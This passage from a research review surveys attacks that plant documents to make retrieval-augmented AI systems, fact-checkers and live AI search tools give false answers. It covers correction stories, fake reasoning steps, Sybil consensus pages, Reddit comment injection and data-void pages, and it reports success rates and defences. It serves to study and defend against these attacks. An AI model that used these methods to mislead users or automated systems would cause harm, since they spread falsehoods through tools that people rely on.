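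It is also unclear how much the true facts contribute. Wang and colleagues built the attack up in steps on Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2. Against AstuteRAG, a bare false claim succeeded 19% of the time, and adding an invented event raised that to 34%. Tying the event to known facts left the rate at 34%. A rewrite that stated the false answer at the start and end and cited unnamed authorities produced the largest gain, to 54%. Naming the authorities raised the rate to 61%. Against MADAM-RAG, however, adding the true facts raised success from 52% to 64%.

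An update story can work on questions with fixed answers as well as on those whose answers change, such as who runs a company. Against AstuteRAG, the attack succeeded on 40% of the Natural Questions with fixed answers and 34% of those with changeable ones. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 39% of the fixed and 53% of the changeable. A founding date like Tarnwick's is therefore a possible target, since an attacker can always claim that someone has found an older record.

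### Conceding the true answer

In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*. Their planted page presents the true answer as an earlier official record and then reports a correction. For a question about how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* had, the page said that records had first listed 23 and that later studio records confirmed 24. Llama-3.1-8B repeated this story and answered 24. The page dated the first listing to January 2013, more than two years before the season aired, so a simple check of the dates would have exposed it.

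With that model and Contriever, the new attack succeeded on 82% of Natural Questions, 82% of HotpotQA and 40% of MS MARCO questions. A single PoisonedRAG document succeeded on 34%, 33% and 14%, respectively. CorruptRAG beat the new attack on MS MARCO, with 60%. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, the new attack averaged 60%, CorruptRAG 56% and AuthChain 53%. Each had the highest success rate in four combinations, so no single style of persuasion was clearly the best.

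Zhao and colleagues also varied how the page treated the true answer, while keeping the story of a correction. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 60% when the page did not mention the true answer, 73% when it denied it and 82% when it conceded it. The difference between denying and conceding could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Conceding the true answer clearly worked better than leaving it out, perhaps because it gave the model an explanation for the genuine pages it was also reading.

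The attackers in this study first questioned the target system to learn which sources it trusted. That step may be unnecessary, since attacks without it succeeded 73%, 77% and 41% of the time on the three question sets, and none of these rates showed a statistically significant difference from attacks that included it.

AstuteRAG was the most effective defence on average, cutting attack success to 30%, 46% and 21%. Having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers was nearly as effective, at 43%, 39% and 20%. Rewording the retrieved documents reduced attack success much less, because it leaves the story of a correction intact.

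### Reasoning for the model to follow

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, planted documents that resemble those steps. Each document raises a question, goes through some evidence and arrives at the false answer, in roughly the order the target model would. The attacker then reads the model's response, finds the evidence that led it to reject the document, and revises the document to rebut that evidence.

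The main tests used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, with 100 questions from each of the usual three sets. First drafts succeeded on 21–47% of questions. After up to three rounds of revision, the documents succeeded on 52–80%, with Qwen3 the easiest to mislead and GLM-4.5 the hardest.

Song and colleagues compared other attacks on two smaller models, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version trained to reason.

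| Attack | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the other documents | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG, one document | 58% | 51% |
| AdversarialCoT, first draft | 53% | 56% |
| AdversarialCoT, revised | 72% | 74% |

The training in reasoning halved the success of open commands but did not protect against false reasoning. Most of AdversarialCoT's lead came from revision, which the other attacks did not get. Its first drafts were only slightly better than PoisonedRAG on the reasoning model and slightly worse on the ordinary one. The retriever returned these drafts less often than PoisonedRAG's documents, but when it did, they misled the reasoning model 76% of the time, against 52% for PoisonedRAG.

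This attacker needs far more access than the others, because the system must show both its reasoning and the documents it retrieved. Documents tuned to one model usually worked less well on another. Song and colleagues did not test any defences, so it is not known whether AstuteRAG or a similar system would stop the attack.

### Text that survives processing

Cutting a long, carefully argued page into chunks can weaken it by separating the claim from its support. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted text that still works after such a cut. They rewarded text that a retriever would find, that misled a stand-in generator, that read fluently and that worked for several wordings of the question. They also split the text at random points and rewarded the model if either piece still worked.

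The main tests used questions about the Harry Potter books, with text split into 128-token chunks and the three best chunks retrieved for each question. With Llama3-8b as the generator, Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions and AuthChain, the next best, on 54%. Confundo's texts averaged 31 words and AuthChain's 115, so Confundo's were much more likely to fit in one chunk.

The example that Hu and colleagues print states the false answer three times in plain sentences. It doesn't appeal to authority, claim to be an update or give any reasoning. Repetition may be enough when the question concerns a passing moment in a novel, which few other passages describe and the model may not remember. The example is weaker evidence about questions that many genuine pages answer clearly.

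Reranking cut Confundo's success from 88% to 78%. Hu and colleagues also tried rewording the question, the retrieved text or both, and rewording both worked best of the three. When users phrased the question differently from what the attacker expected, Confundo lost 7% and the older attacks lost 40–50%. *One Shot Dominance* reported that AuthChain lost at most six percentage points under rephrasing, and sometimes gained. The earlier tests used short passages, whereas Hu and colleagues' system split documents into chunks, which may explain the disagreement.

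### What counts as a successful attack

The success rates in these papers do not all measure the same thing. *One Shot Dominance* measures success by simple string matching. For one combination of model and question set, it reports that authority text alone succeeded on 69 of 100 questions. The retriever returned that text for only 68, so at least one success must have had another cause.

A stricter form of string matching counts an attack as successful only if the output contains the false answer and lacks the true one. Wang and colleagues show that this rule can miss successful attacks, especially on debate-based systems. In one example, the question was when workers laid the first underwater cable beneath the English Channel. The true answer was 1850, and the attacker's was 1851. MADAM-RAG replied that both were correct, depending on what "laid" means. Because the reply contained 1850,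 the attack was counted as a failure, even though the planted page had led the system to present a settled date as open to interpretation.

The rule also gives the wrong result when one answer contains the other. When asked where the mitochondria are in a sperm cell, the system endorsed the attacker's answer, "head and midpiece". The correct answer, "midpiece", appeared in the output, so the rule again counted the attack as a failure.

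Wang and colleagues instead used a language model to sort each output into one of four groups: only the true answer, only the false answer, both, or neither. Its labels matched human ones on 293 of 300 outputs. Researchers still have to decide how to count outputs that give both answers. PURPOSE's headline rate on MADAM-RAG, 33%, includes these hedged answers. Without them, the rate is 18%, and PURPOSE's lead over the attack from *The RAG Paradox* shrinks from eight percentage points to three. On the other systems, hedged answers are rare, so the choice hardly matters.

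Neither count is entirely right. A system misleads the user if it says that 1850 and 1851 are both correct, but it has arguably done its job if it says that one source disagrees with four others, because the user has learned something useful. In the basketball example, MADAM-RAG went from the useful kind of answer to the misleading kind. After one round of debate, it noted that the supposed review had no support in accepted NBA history. Four agents then agreed on Abdul-Jabbar, but the agent with the planted page kept its answer, and the system ended by naming both players.

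Zhao and colleagues count hedged answers as failed attacks and retested two earlier attacks under that rule. Like the AuthChain researchers, they used Llama 3 70B, Contriever, five documents per question and one planted document.

| Attack and study | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, in *One Shot Dominance* | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| AuthChain, in Zhao and colleagues | 54% | 61% | 28% |
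| PoisonedRAG, in *One Shot Dominance* | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| PoisonedRAG, in Zhao and colleagues | 30% | 27% | 13% |

Differences in scoring cannot explain all of these gaps, because the two teams also generated their planted documents separately. Retrieval rates can also differ. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt AuthChain, the retriever returned the planted document for 66% of MS MARCO questions, compared with 91% in the original paper. A success rate for one planted document in one paper is therefore hard to apply to another, even when the model, the retriever and the questions are the same.

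## Making many planted documents appear to agree

An attacker who can plant several pages can make them agree with each other. The result is manufactured consensus, which is agreement among documents that look independent but come from one attacker. Researchers use the term "Sybil documents" for documents that pose as separate sources for the same false claim.

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. Each independent report multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

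odds after n reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose three pages date Tarnwick Instruments to 1974, and each page is four times as likely to appear if that date is right than if it is wrong. If three writers checked separate records, the odds that the date is right rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of the writers copied the third, the odds rise only fourfold, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the original was right. If an attacker wrote all three pages, the odds should not rise, because the attacker would have published them whatever the true year.

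### Whether models count copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models treat copies of a report as extra evidence. They used 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check against memory, and attributed the reports to mostly invented news outlets. When asked whether each claim was true, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims without a report. The table shows how many they accepted with different kinds of evidence.

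| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

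Copies strongly influenced the two small models. Gemini Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but its rise to 100% with varied wording could not. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so an attacker would gain little from planting more.

Repeating a report made the models accept more claims even when they could answer "unsure" instead of having to choose true or false. With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

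Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies of a planted report than with three. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit, but it still accepted only 61% of claims when those answers were excluded. Three copies persuaded Llama only when they were attributed to different outlets. But attributing identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News made phi4 and Gemini Pro less likely to accept them, perhaps because identical text from three rival organisations looks suspicious.

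Adding a note that tells a model its sources are copies is an unreliable defence. The two small models mostly ignored the note. Gemini Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including true ones, even though it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single unlabelled report. When the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. Such a note could therefore make a model reject genuine reports that happen to agree.

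Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that exact repeats of a message had much less effect than the first copy. They gave nine models arithmetic problems along with up to eight copies of a message, presented as tool output, that reported a wrong answer. They then measured the logarithm of the odds that the model would give the wrong answer instead of the right one. If every copy had counted equally, eight copies would have raised this figure eight times as much as one. For Llama-3.1-8B, one copy raised it by 15.5 and eight copies raised it by 14.9. Gemma-4-E4B showed the largest difference between one copy and eight, from 22.6 to 28.6.

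The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because in both, repetition worked better when the messages looked less like repeats. A calculator that reports the same number eight times is obviously one source, whereas the copies that persuaded Llama carried the names of different outlets. Kawada and Kellis also found that a second message of a different kind had some further effect, though less than it would have had alone.

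A message's claimed origin also affected how much weight the models gave it. All nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when it appeared as tool output than when it came from the user. Within the user's message, they adopted it more often when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. These were arithmetic tasks, so the effects may differ in size for documents. But anyone who can write the text can claim that a number came from a calculator, or that a founding date came from a registry.

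### Six passages for one false answer

In the copies study, nothing contradicted the false reports. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests what happens when genuine evidence is also present. For each question, Lee and Kim had a language model write six passages of about 100 words supporting the same false answer. They call the passages polymorphic because the wording varies. A second model checked the passages, and they dropped any group in which three or more supported only the true answer. That left 2,982 groups, for questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

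They measured variety by word overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two passages is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If each passage has 60 distinct words and they share 30, the overlap is 30/90, or 0.33. Lee and Kim's varied groups of passages had an average overlap of 0.32. For comparison, they also made groups of near-identical passages, with an overlap of about 1.

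They sorted every answer into one of four outcomes: correct, the attacker's answer, an abstention, or another wrong answer. They fixed the ten documents the model read so that differences in retrieval would not affect the comparison: six planted documents, two genuine passages supporting the true answer, and two filler documents. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions.

| Planted passages | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
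|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Varying the wording of the planted documents made the attacker's answer nearly six times as common. But near-identical copies reduced accuracy at least as much, because they led to more abstentions and more wrong answers other than the attacker's. An attacker who only wanted to keep people from learning the truth could therefore use near-identical copies, if no filter removed them.

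It is not clear why so many answers to the near-identical passages were wrong in some other way. Strict scoring may explain some of these errors, since an answer had to match the listed wording exactly after minor clean-up. The comparison also covers only one model and one mix of documents, and Lee and Kim note that the size of the difference depends on that mix.

They then ran the varied passages on five models with the full set of questions.

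| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47% | 19% | 21% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 15% | 17% | 49% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 18% | 21% | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 14% | 22% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 12% | 16% | 48% | 23% |

The last four columns are for the fixed mix of ten documents. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B look equally vulnerable by attack success rate, but Qwen tended to abstain while GPT-OSS tended to give a wrong answer other than the attacker's. Some of that difference is an artefact, because GPT-OSS ran out of space before finishing 14–23% of its answers and the scoring counted those as other wrong answers.

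In a more realistic test, the planted passages had to compete for the ten places, and on average about four of the six got one. The attacker's answer then appeared 15–22% of the time. Abstentions and other wrong answers together made up 47–66% of answers, but the attack did not cause most of them, since they made up 52–71% without any planted text.

Under the fixed mix, Qwen2.5-72B still correctly answered 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. It gave the attacker's answer to 26%, abstained on 31% and gave other wrong answers to 12%. The attacker's share may be slightly low because some planted groups didn't support the false answer well enough. In a hand check of 100 groups, 76% met the researchers' strictest standard for that support, and the attacker's answer was 3.6 percentage points more common on average for those groups.

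### Filters for repeated text

Lee and Kim also tested whether filters could spot the planted groups. A word-overlap filter flags passages that share too many words, while an embedding filter flags passages whose vectors are too close together. The table's false-alarm rate is how often a filter flagged a pair of genuine passages on the same topic.

| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Varied groups caught | False alarms |
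|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity, 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle embedding threshold is a worse compromise than it looks, because its false alarms are counted per pair and ten documents form 45 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1.8% chance of a false alarm, 56% of clean searches with ten documents on one topic would contain at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because false alarms tend to involve the same documents and some results are off topic. Lee and Kim's attacker also varied only the wording and did not try to keep the embeddings apart.

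A filter that flags text with a perplexity below 100 caught at least 95% of both kinds of group, but plenty of ordinary prose also falls below 100. Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for this filter.

Repeated text can also be legitimate. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies came from wire services, shared ownership or syndication. Deleting duplicates would do little harm, since one copy could stay, but treating repetition as a sign of an attack would flag a lot of ordinary news.

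Their own text filter caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it caught none. Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing names, numbers and quotations, which a rewrite tends to keep:

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

The test scores the later of two articles by the share of its items that do not appear in the earlier one. An article with 10 items, 2 of them new, scores 0.2, and the test treats any article scoring below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, and 74% when phi4 also added invented details. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. But it caught 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier article, because journalists usually add material of their own.

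The researchers then used the filters to protect a model that keeps learning from the news. A judge model must approve each claim before the other model learns it, and in the protected version the judge sees only one report from each group of detected copies. The results below are from tests that used real articles with claims inserted into them and phi4 as the judge.

| Source of the false reports | False claims accepted, all reports shown | False claims accepted, one per group |
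|---|---|---|
| Copies of one article | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites of one article | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two colluding sources that do not copy each other | 62% | 61% |

The improvement for plain copies is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text filter to find those copies. Accepted true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points, but they fell by 10 points when Llama 3.2 was the judge, because repetition had led it to accept true claims too.

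The last row is closest to a careful attacker's method. If someone writes five pages about Tarnwick from scratch, with different names and details in each, the filters have little to detect because nothing was copied. The pages share only the founding year, which honest sources would also share.

### Separate evidence for each part of a claim

Planted documents can also support each other without making the same statement. He, Li and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *FACT2FICTION* to attack automated fact-checkers, which often split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers into a verdict. An attacker who plants evidence only for the main claim may not affect the answers to the smaller questions.

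One test claim was that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted page in the style of PoisonedRAG might quote friends confirming the letter. But a fact-checker would also ask who first published the story, which was a satirical website. The planted page does not address where the story came from, so the system can still find out that the letter is a joke.

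Fact2Fiction predicts the smaller questions and plants an answer to each, keeping the answers consistent with one false story. It also uses the fact-checker's published explanation of its original verdict to find which evidence the system relied on, so the attacker can contradict that evidence and plant more documents where they will have the most effect. In the Tarnwick case, the planted pages would not need to state the founding year. One might describe the firm's first scale, sold in 1975, and another might describe its tenth anniversary in 1984.

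He et al. tested the attack on two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, and on a simple system that searches for the whole claim at once. For each system, they used about 270 real claims that it had judged correctly before the attack. Each claim came with an average of 823 genuine pieces of evidence, to which the attacker added roughly 8 to 66 short texts (1–8% of the genuine total). An attack succeeded if it changed the verdict from supported to refuted or vice versa.

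| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |
| Simple system | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |

Splitting the claim gave some protection against PoisonedRAG and much less against Fact2Fiction. Better retrieval explains only part of Fact2Fiction's lead. On DEFAME at the 1% level, planted texts made up about 65% of the retrieved evidence under both attacks, yet the share of verdicts reversed was 8.9 percentage points higher under Fact2Fiction. PoisonedRAG also gained little from additional documents, probably because they repeated the same point.

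The published explanations helped most when the attacker had few documents. At the 1% level, Fact2Fiction's success on InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6% when it spread its documents evenly over the smaller questions instead of concentrating them on those the explanation emphasised. Ignoring the explanation when writing the false answers cut success only to 43.4%. *The RAG Paradox* had found that attackers gain little from studying the wording of cited pages. An explanation of how a system reached its verdict seems more useful to them.

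Some reversals may have little to do with how cleverly the evidence was written. A naive attack that restated a false claim, or said that a true one was false, reversed 15–20% of verdicts on the two fact-checkers. Some of those reversals could be random, since the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary.

A filter that discards tightly clustered documents worked better against PoisonedRAG than against Fact2Fiction, whose texts answer different questions and so are further apart. At the 1% level on DEFAME, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success from 33.5% to 10.0% and Fact2Fiction's from 42.4% to 26.0%. Rewording the claim before checking it cut Fact2Fiction's success by only 3.0 points on DEFAME and 6.6 on InFact.

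### When the fragments are true

Fact2Fiction still relies on false statements, which a good enough fact-checker might catch one by one. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no false statements. The method, Generative Montage, selects true fragments about a news event and arranges them into social media posts that suggest an unsupported conclusion. Accounts controlled by the attacker publish the posts, none of which states the conclusion as a fact.

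In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. An agent concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that he was the first victim, although neither fragment shows the order in which people died.

The researchers tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six events. Each agent first summarised the posts without being told the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. This rate measures how often agents accepted claims that no single post established, some of which may be true. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full method succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when one model wrote the posts from a single prompt.

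Hu and colleagues then had five agents read the same posts and took a majority vote. The groups still accepted 59.6–75.0% of the rumours, and a judge model that read the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7–69.5%. Anyone who saw only the vote would think five agents had confirmed the rumour, though all five had filled the same gap in the same evidence.

Using models from different companies does not protect against planted documents if the models all read the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a test in which three models from three companies read the same fully poisoned documents. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time. Majority voting among separate documents, a common defence, depends on most of those documents being genuine.

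Models may also be prone to the same mistakes. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer that it often produced itself. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common error 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers. If several models tend towards the same error, a planted document containing that error could mislead all of them.

A reviewer's doubt also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic problems with proposed solutions that each broke at least one rule. Most models spotted nearly all the violations when asked only to check a solution. But when asked to solve the problem with the same solution offered as a suggestion, they adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected.

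Hu and colleagues tried a monitor that warns the agent when posts push a conclusion that no single post directly establishes. The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets of posts and 4.4% of ordinary posts about the same events, and its warnings raised the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 5.6–29.0 percentage points. However, it does not combine facts from several posts, so it can also flag sound conclusions. In 61% of the sets that the researchers arranged around claims that were not rumours, no single post established the claim.

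## Attacks on live AI search and research agents

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers added planted documents directly to a collection they controlled. On the open web, a new page has to be indexed by a search engine and compete with genuine pages for ranking. Researchers also can't publish harmful falsehoods where real users might read them. Some therefore intercept real search results and alter them before they reach the AI system. Others publish harmless inventions and check whether AI search tools repeat them.

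### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, took the first approach. A deep-research agent splits a question into parts, runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict the wording of those searches. On many topics, however, they keep returning the same user-generated pages, such as Reddit threads, and an attacker who comments on one of these threads benefits from its existing rank. The researchers scored each page u by how often it recurs:

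ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], summed over the questions q in Q

Q is a set of questions on one topic, and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. The bracket equals 1 if u is among those pages and 0 otherwise, so a page retrieved for 8 of 16 questions scores 0.5.

The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The topics included cancelling a Comcast contract, antivirus software, Mexican restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrency and dietary supplements. User-generated pages, more than half of them on Reddit, made up 17–23% of the pages retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that was retrieved for two or more questions.

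To simulate the attack, software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added text promoting an invented product or service only when a chosen page appeared. In the main test, the agent read only a snippet of about 25 words for each result, and the software added about 13 words to one page's snippet. In a second test, the agent received full Reddit threads, and the software added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them.

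| Test | Agent | Planted text returned | Altered page cited | Invention named | Named when returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, snippets | Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| One page, snippets | STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| One page, snippets | OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |
| Three pages, full threads | Co-STORM | 36% | 36% | 19% | 53% |
| Three pages, full threads | STORM | 76% | 42% | 31% | 41% |
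| Three pages, full threads | OmniThink | 62% | 47% | 18% | 30% |

According to the paper's summary, 38–51% of reports cited the planted text in the one-page test. In the last column of the detailed results, however, 38–51% is the share of reports that named the invention, counting only runs where the agent received the planted text. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the altered page and 22–37% named the invention.

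Altering the snippets of three pages instead of one raised the share of reports naming the invented entity to 33–46%. Success also depended on the topic. When the agents received text promoting an invented roadside-assistance company, they named it in 45–100% of reports, but they named an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. For weight-loss supplements, the planted text never reached any agent, because hardly any user-generated pages appeared repeatedly in the search results.

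After a first draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on supplements recognised that they were already facing such attacks and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on Co-STORM, using 460 questions about supplements. The agent received the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own search logs, which an outsider would not have. For the main test, they also assumed that the snippet would show the added words, although the search engine chooses what to display. Moderators might delete the comment before an agent reads it. On the other hand, the end of a long thread is a poor place for planted text, and a real attacker could try to get a comment voted to the top.

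Newer models may be harder to fool. ConsumerAffairs describes a test, publicised by the marketing agency Fractl, that put an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94–100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest, consistently left it out, with the explanation that it could not verify the company.

Recommendations are also an easier target than settled facts. An invented restaurant can be added to a list of real ones, and an agent is unlikely to find a genuine page saying that it doesn't exist. It would be harder to get an agent to date Tarnwick Instruments to 1974 while it is also reading the archive's page, and the Cornell researchers did not test anything like this.

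### Filtering the text or dropping the sources

Zhang and colleagues used three measures of how predictable text is to compare 300 altered snippets with 300 clean ones of the same length. The best measure scored 0.675 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. The altered snippets were more predictable, so a filter that rejects text with high perplexity (low predictability) would discard genuine comments first.

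The researchers also checked whether an attack made the finished report look unusual. Reports from successful attacks had a similarity of 0.86–0.89 to clean reports on the same question, compared with 0.72–0.80 between clean reports on different questions within a topic. This is a weak test, because two reports on the same question should be alike anyway, but it does show that the attack left most of the report unchanged. The researchers estimated that screening every retrieved page with a language model would add 33–61% to the number of model calls, but did not measure how many planted comments it would catch.

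Dropping user-generated content blocks this attack, at least on the sites that the system drops. When the researchers blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A judge model's average quality score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. These losses are small, although the paper's summary says that blocking degrades the reports. The researchers argue that their measures may miss the value of first-hand accounts, which is plausible but untested. A fixed blocklist would also miss other pages that outsiders can edit, as well as hacked pages on reputable sites.

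Commercial products differ in how often they cite user-generated pages. On the same 176 questions, these pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers could not attack either product without publishing planted text on the live web.

### The made-up concept that AI search tools cited

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published invented material on the live web, chosen to be harmless. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions to see which sites each tool cited. Four of the tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) serve mainly English-language users, and six serve mainly Chinese users. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites supplied 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently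 cited sites, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

In April 2026, the researchers posted articles on three topics to nine platforms that the tools tended to cite. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained invented names and figures that the researchers could recognise in later answers.

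| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Later answers citing one | Later answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns start from the day each tool first cited an article, and they leave out tools that never did. Over the whole week and all ten tools, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

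*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that four English-web tools had cited articles on the made-up concept, but that articles on the other topics mostly went uncited. None of the four cited the articles on the keyboard, and only Perplexity cited those on programmers. In its later answers about the concept, Perplexity cited an article 37% of the time but never repeated an invented detail. A citation therefore doesn't prove that a tool adopted the article's claims.

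It is not clear why the keyboard did so much worse than the concept, since both were invented. Questions about which keyboard to buy probably bring up many real products, while the concept had no real alternatives to compete with, but Liu and colleagues note that their topics differed in several ways at once. They tested ten more invented topics, with three posts on each. Posts on nine of the topics were cited at least once, while those on the tenth, a storage box for scents, were never cited in 210 answers. Across all ten topics, 32% of answers cited a post and 29% repeated an invented detail.

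The choice of platform mattered a great deal. For each of five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a platform the tools often cited and a matching article on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited platform showed up first every time. The best result on the other platforms took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week.

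Removing a false page may not help immediately. The researchers deleted the original articles after 11 days, but Doubao, a Chinese tool, was still citing the invented concept when the experiment ended four days later.

They also paid a marketing service $14 to promote another invented research topic. The seller published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

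### Why questions with few genuine sources are easier targets

Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which searches find little or nothing reliable, and Tarnwick is close to being one. A planted page on such a subject has few competitors for a place in the search results, and neither genuine pages nor the model's memory is likely to contradict it.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested 56 such subjects by publishing one page on each. One page offered an explanation of why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They counted a response as a success if it used the page's content, cited the page or listed it as a source.

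| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, indexed automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Planted pages appeared in 31% of the 504 responses. Whether a page was indexed mattered much more than how it was written. Features such as statistics, citations and an early summary made no detectable difference, but only ten pages lacked them, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The attacks succeeded most often with claims tied to a recent event and least often with loaded questions about conspiracies, perhaps because such questions trigger the models' safeguards.

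Sceptical questions had little effect on whether the planted page appeared, but they made warnings more common. Only 27% of the responses that cited or used a planted page expressed doubt about it. With sceptical questions, the share was 54% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini.

These rates apply to people who already ask about the attacker's subject, because every question contained the attacker's term or claim. An attacker would first have to spread that term, for example on a parents' forum. Guerra and colleagues also had no comparison group of well-covered subjects, so they cannot show how much easier data voids are to exploit. The best evidence on that is indirect. The invented concept had higher rates than the programmer debate, and in the small live test in *The RAG Paradox*, false pages about invented people did better than false pages on everyday questions.

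### Fake shops and fake support numbers

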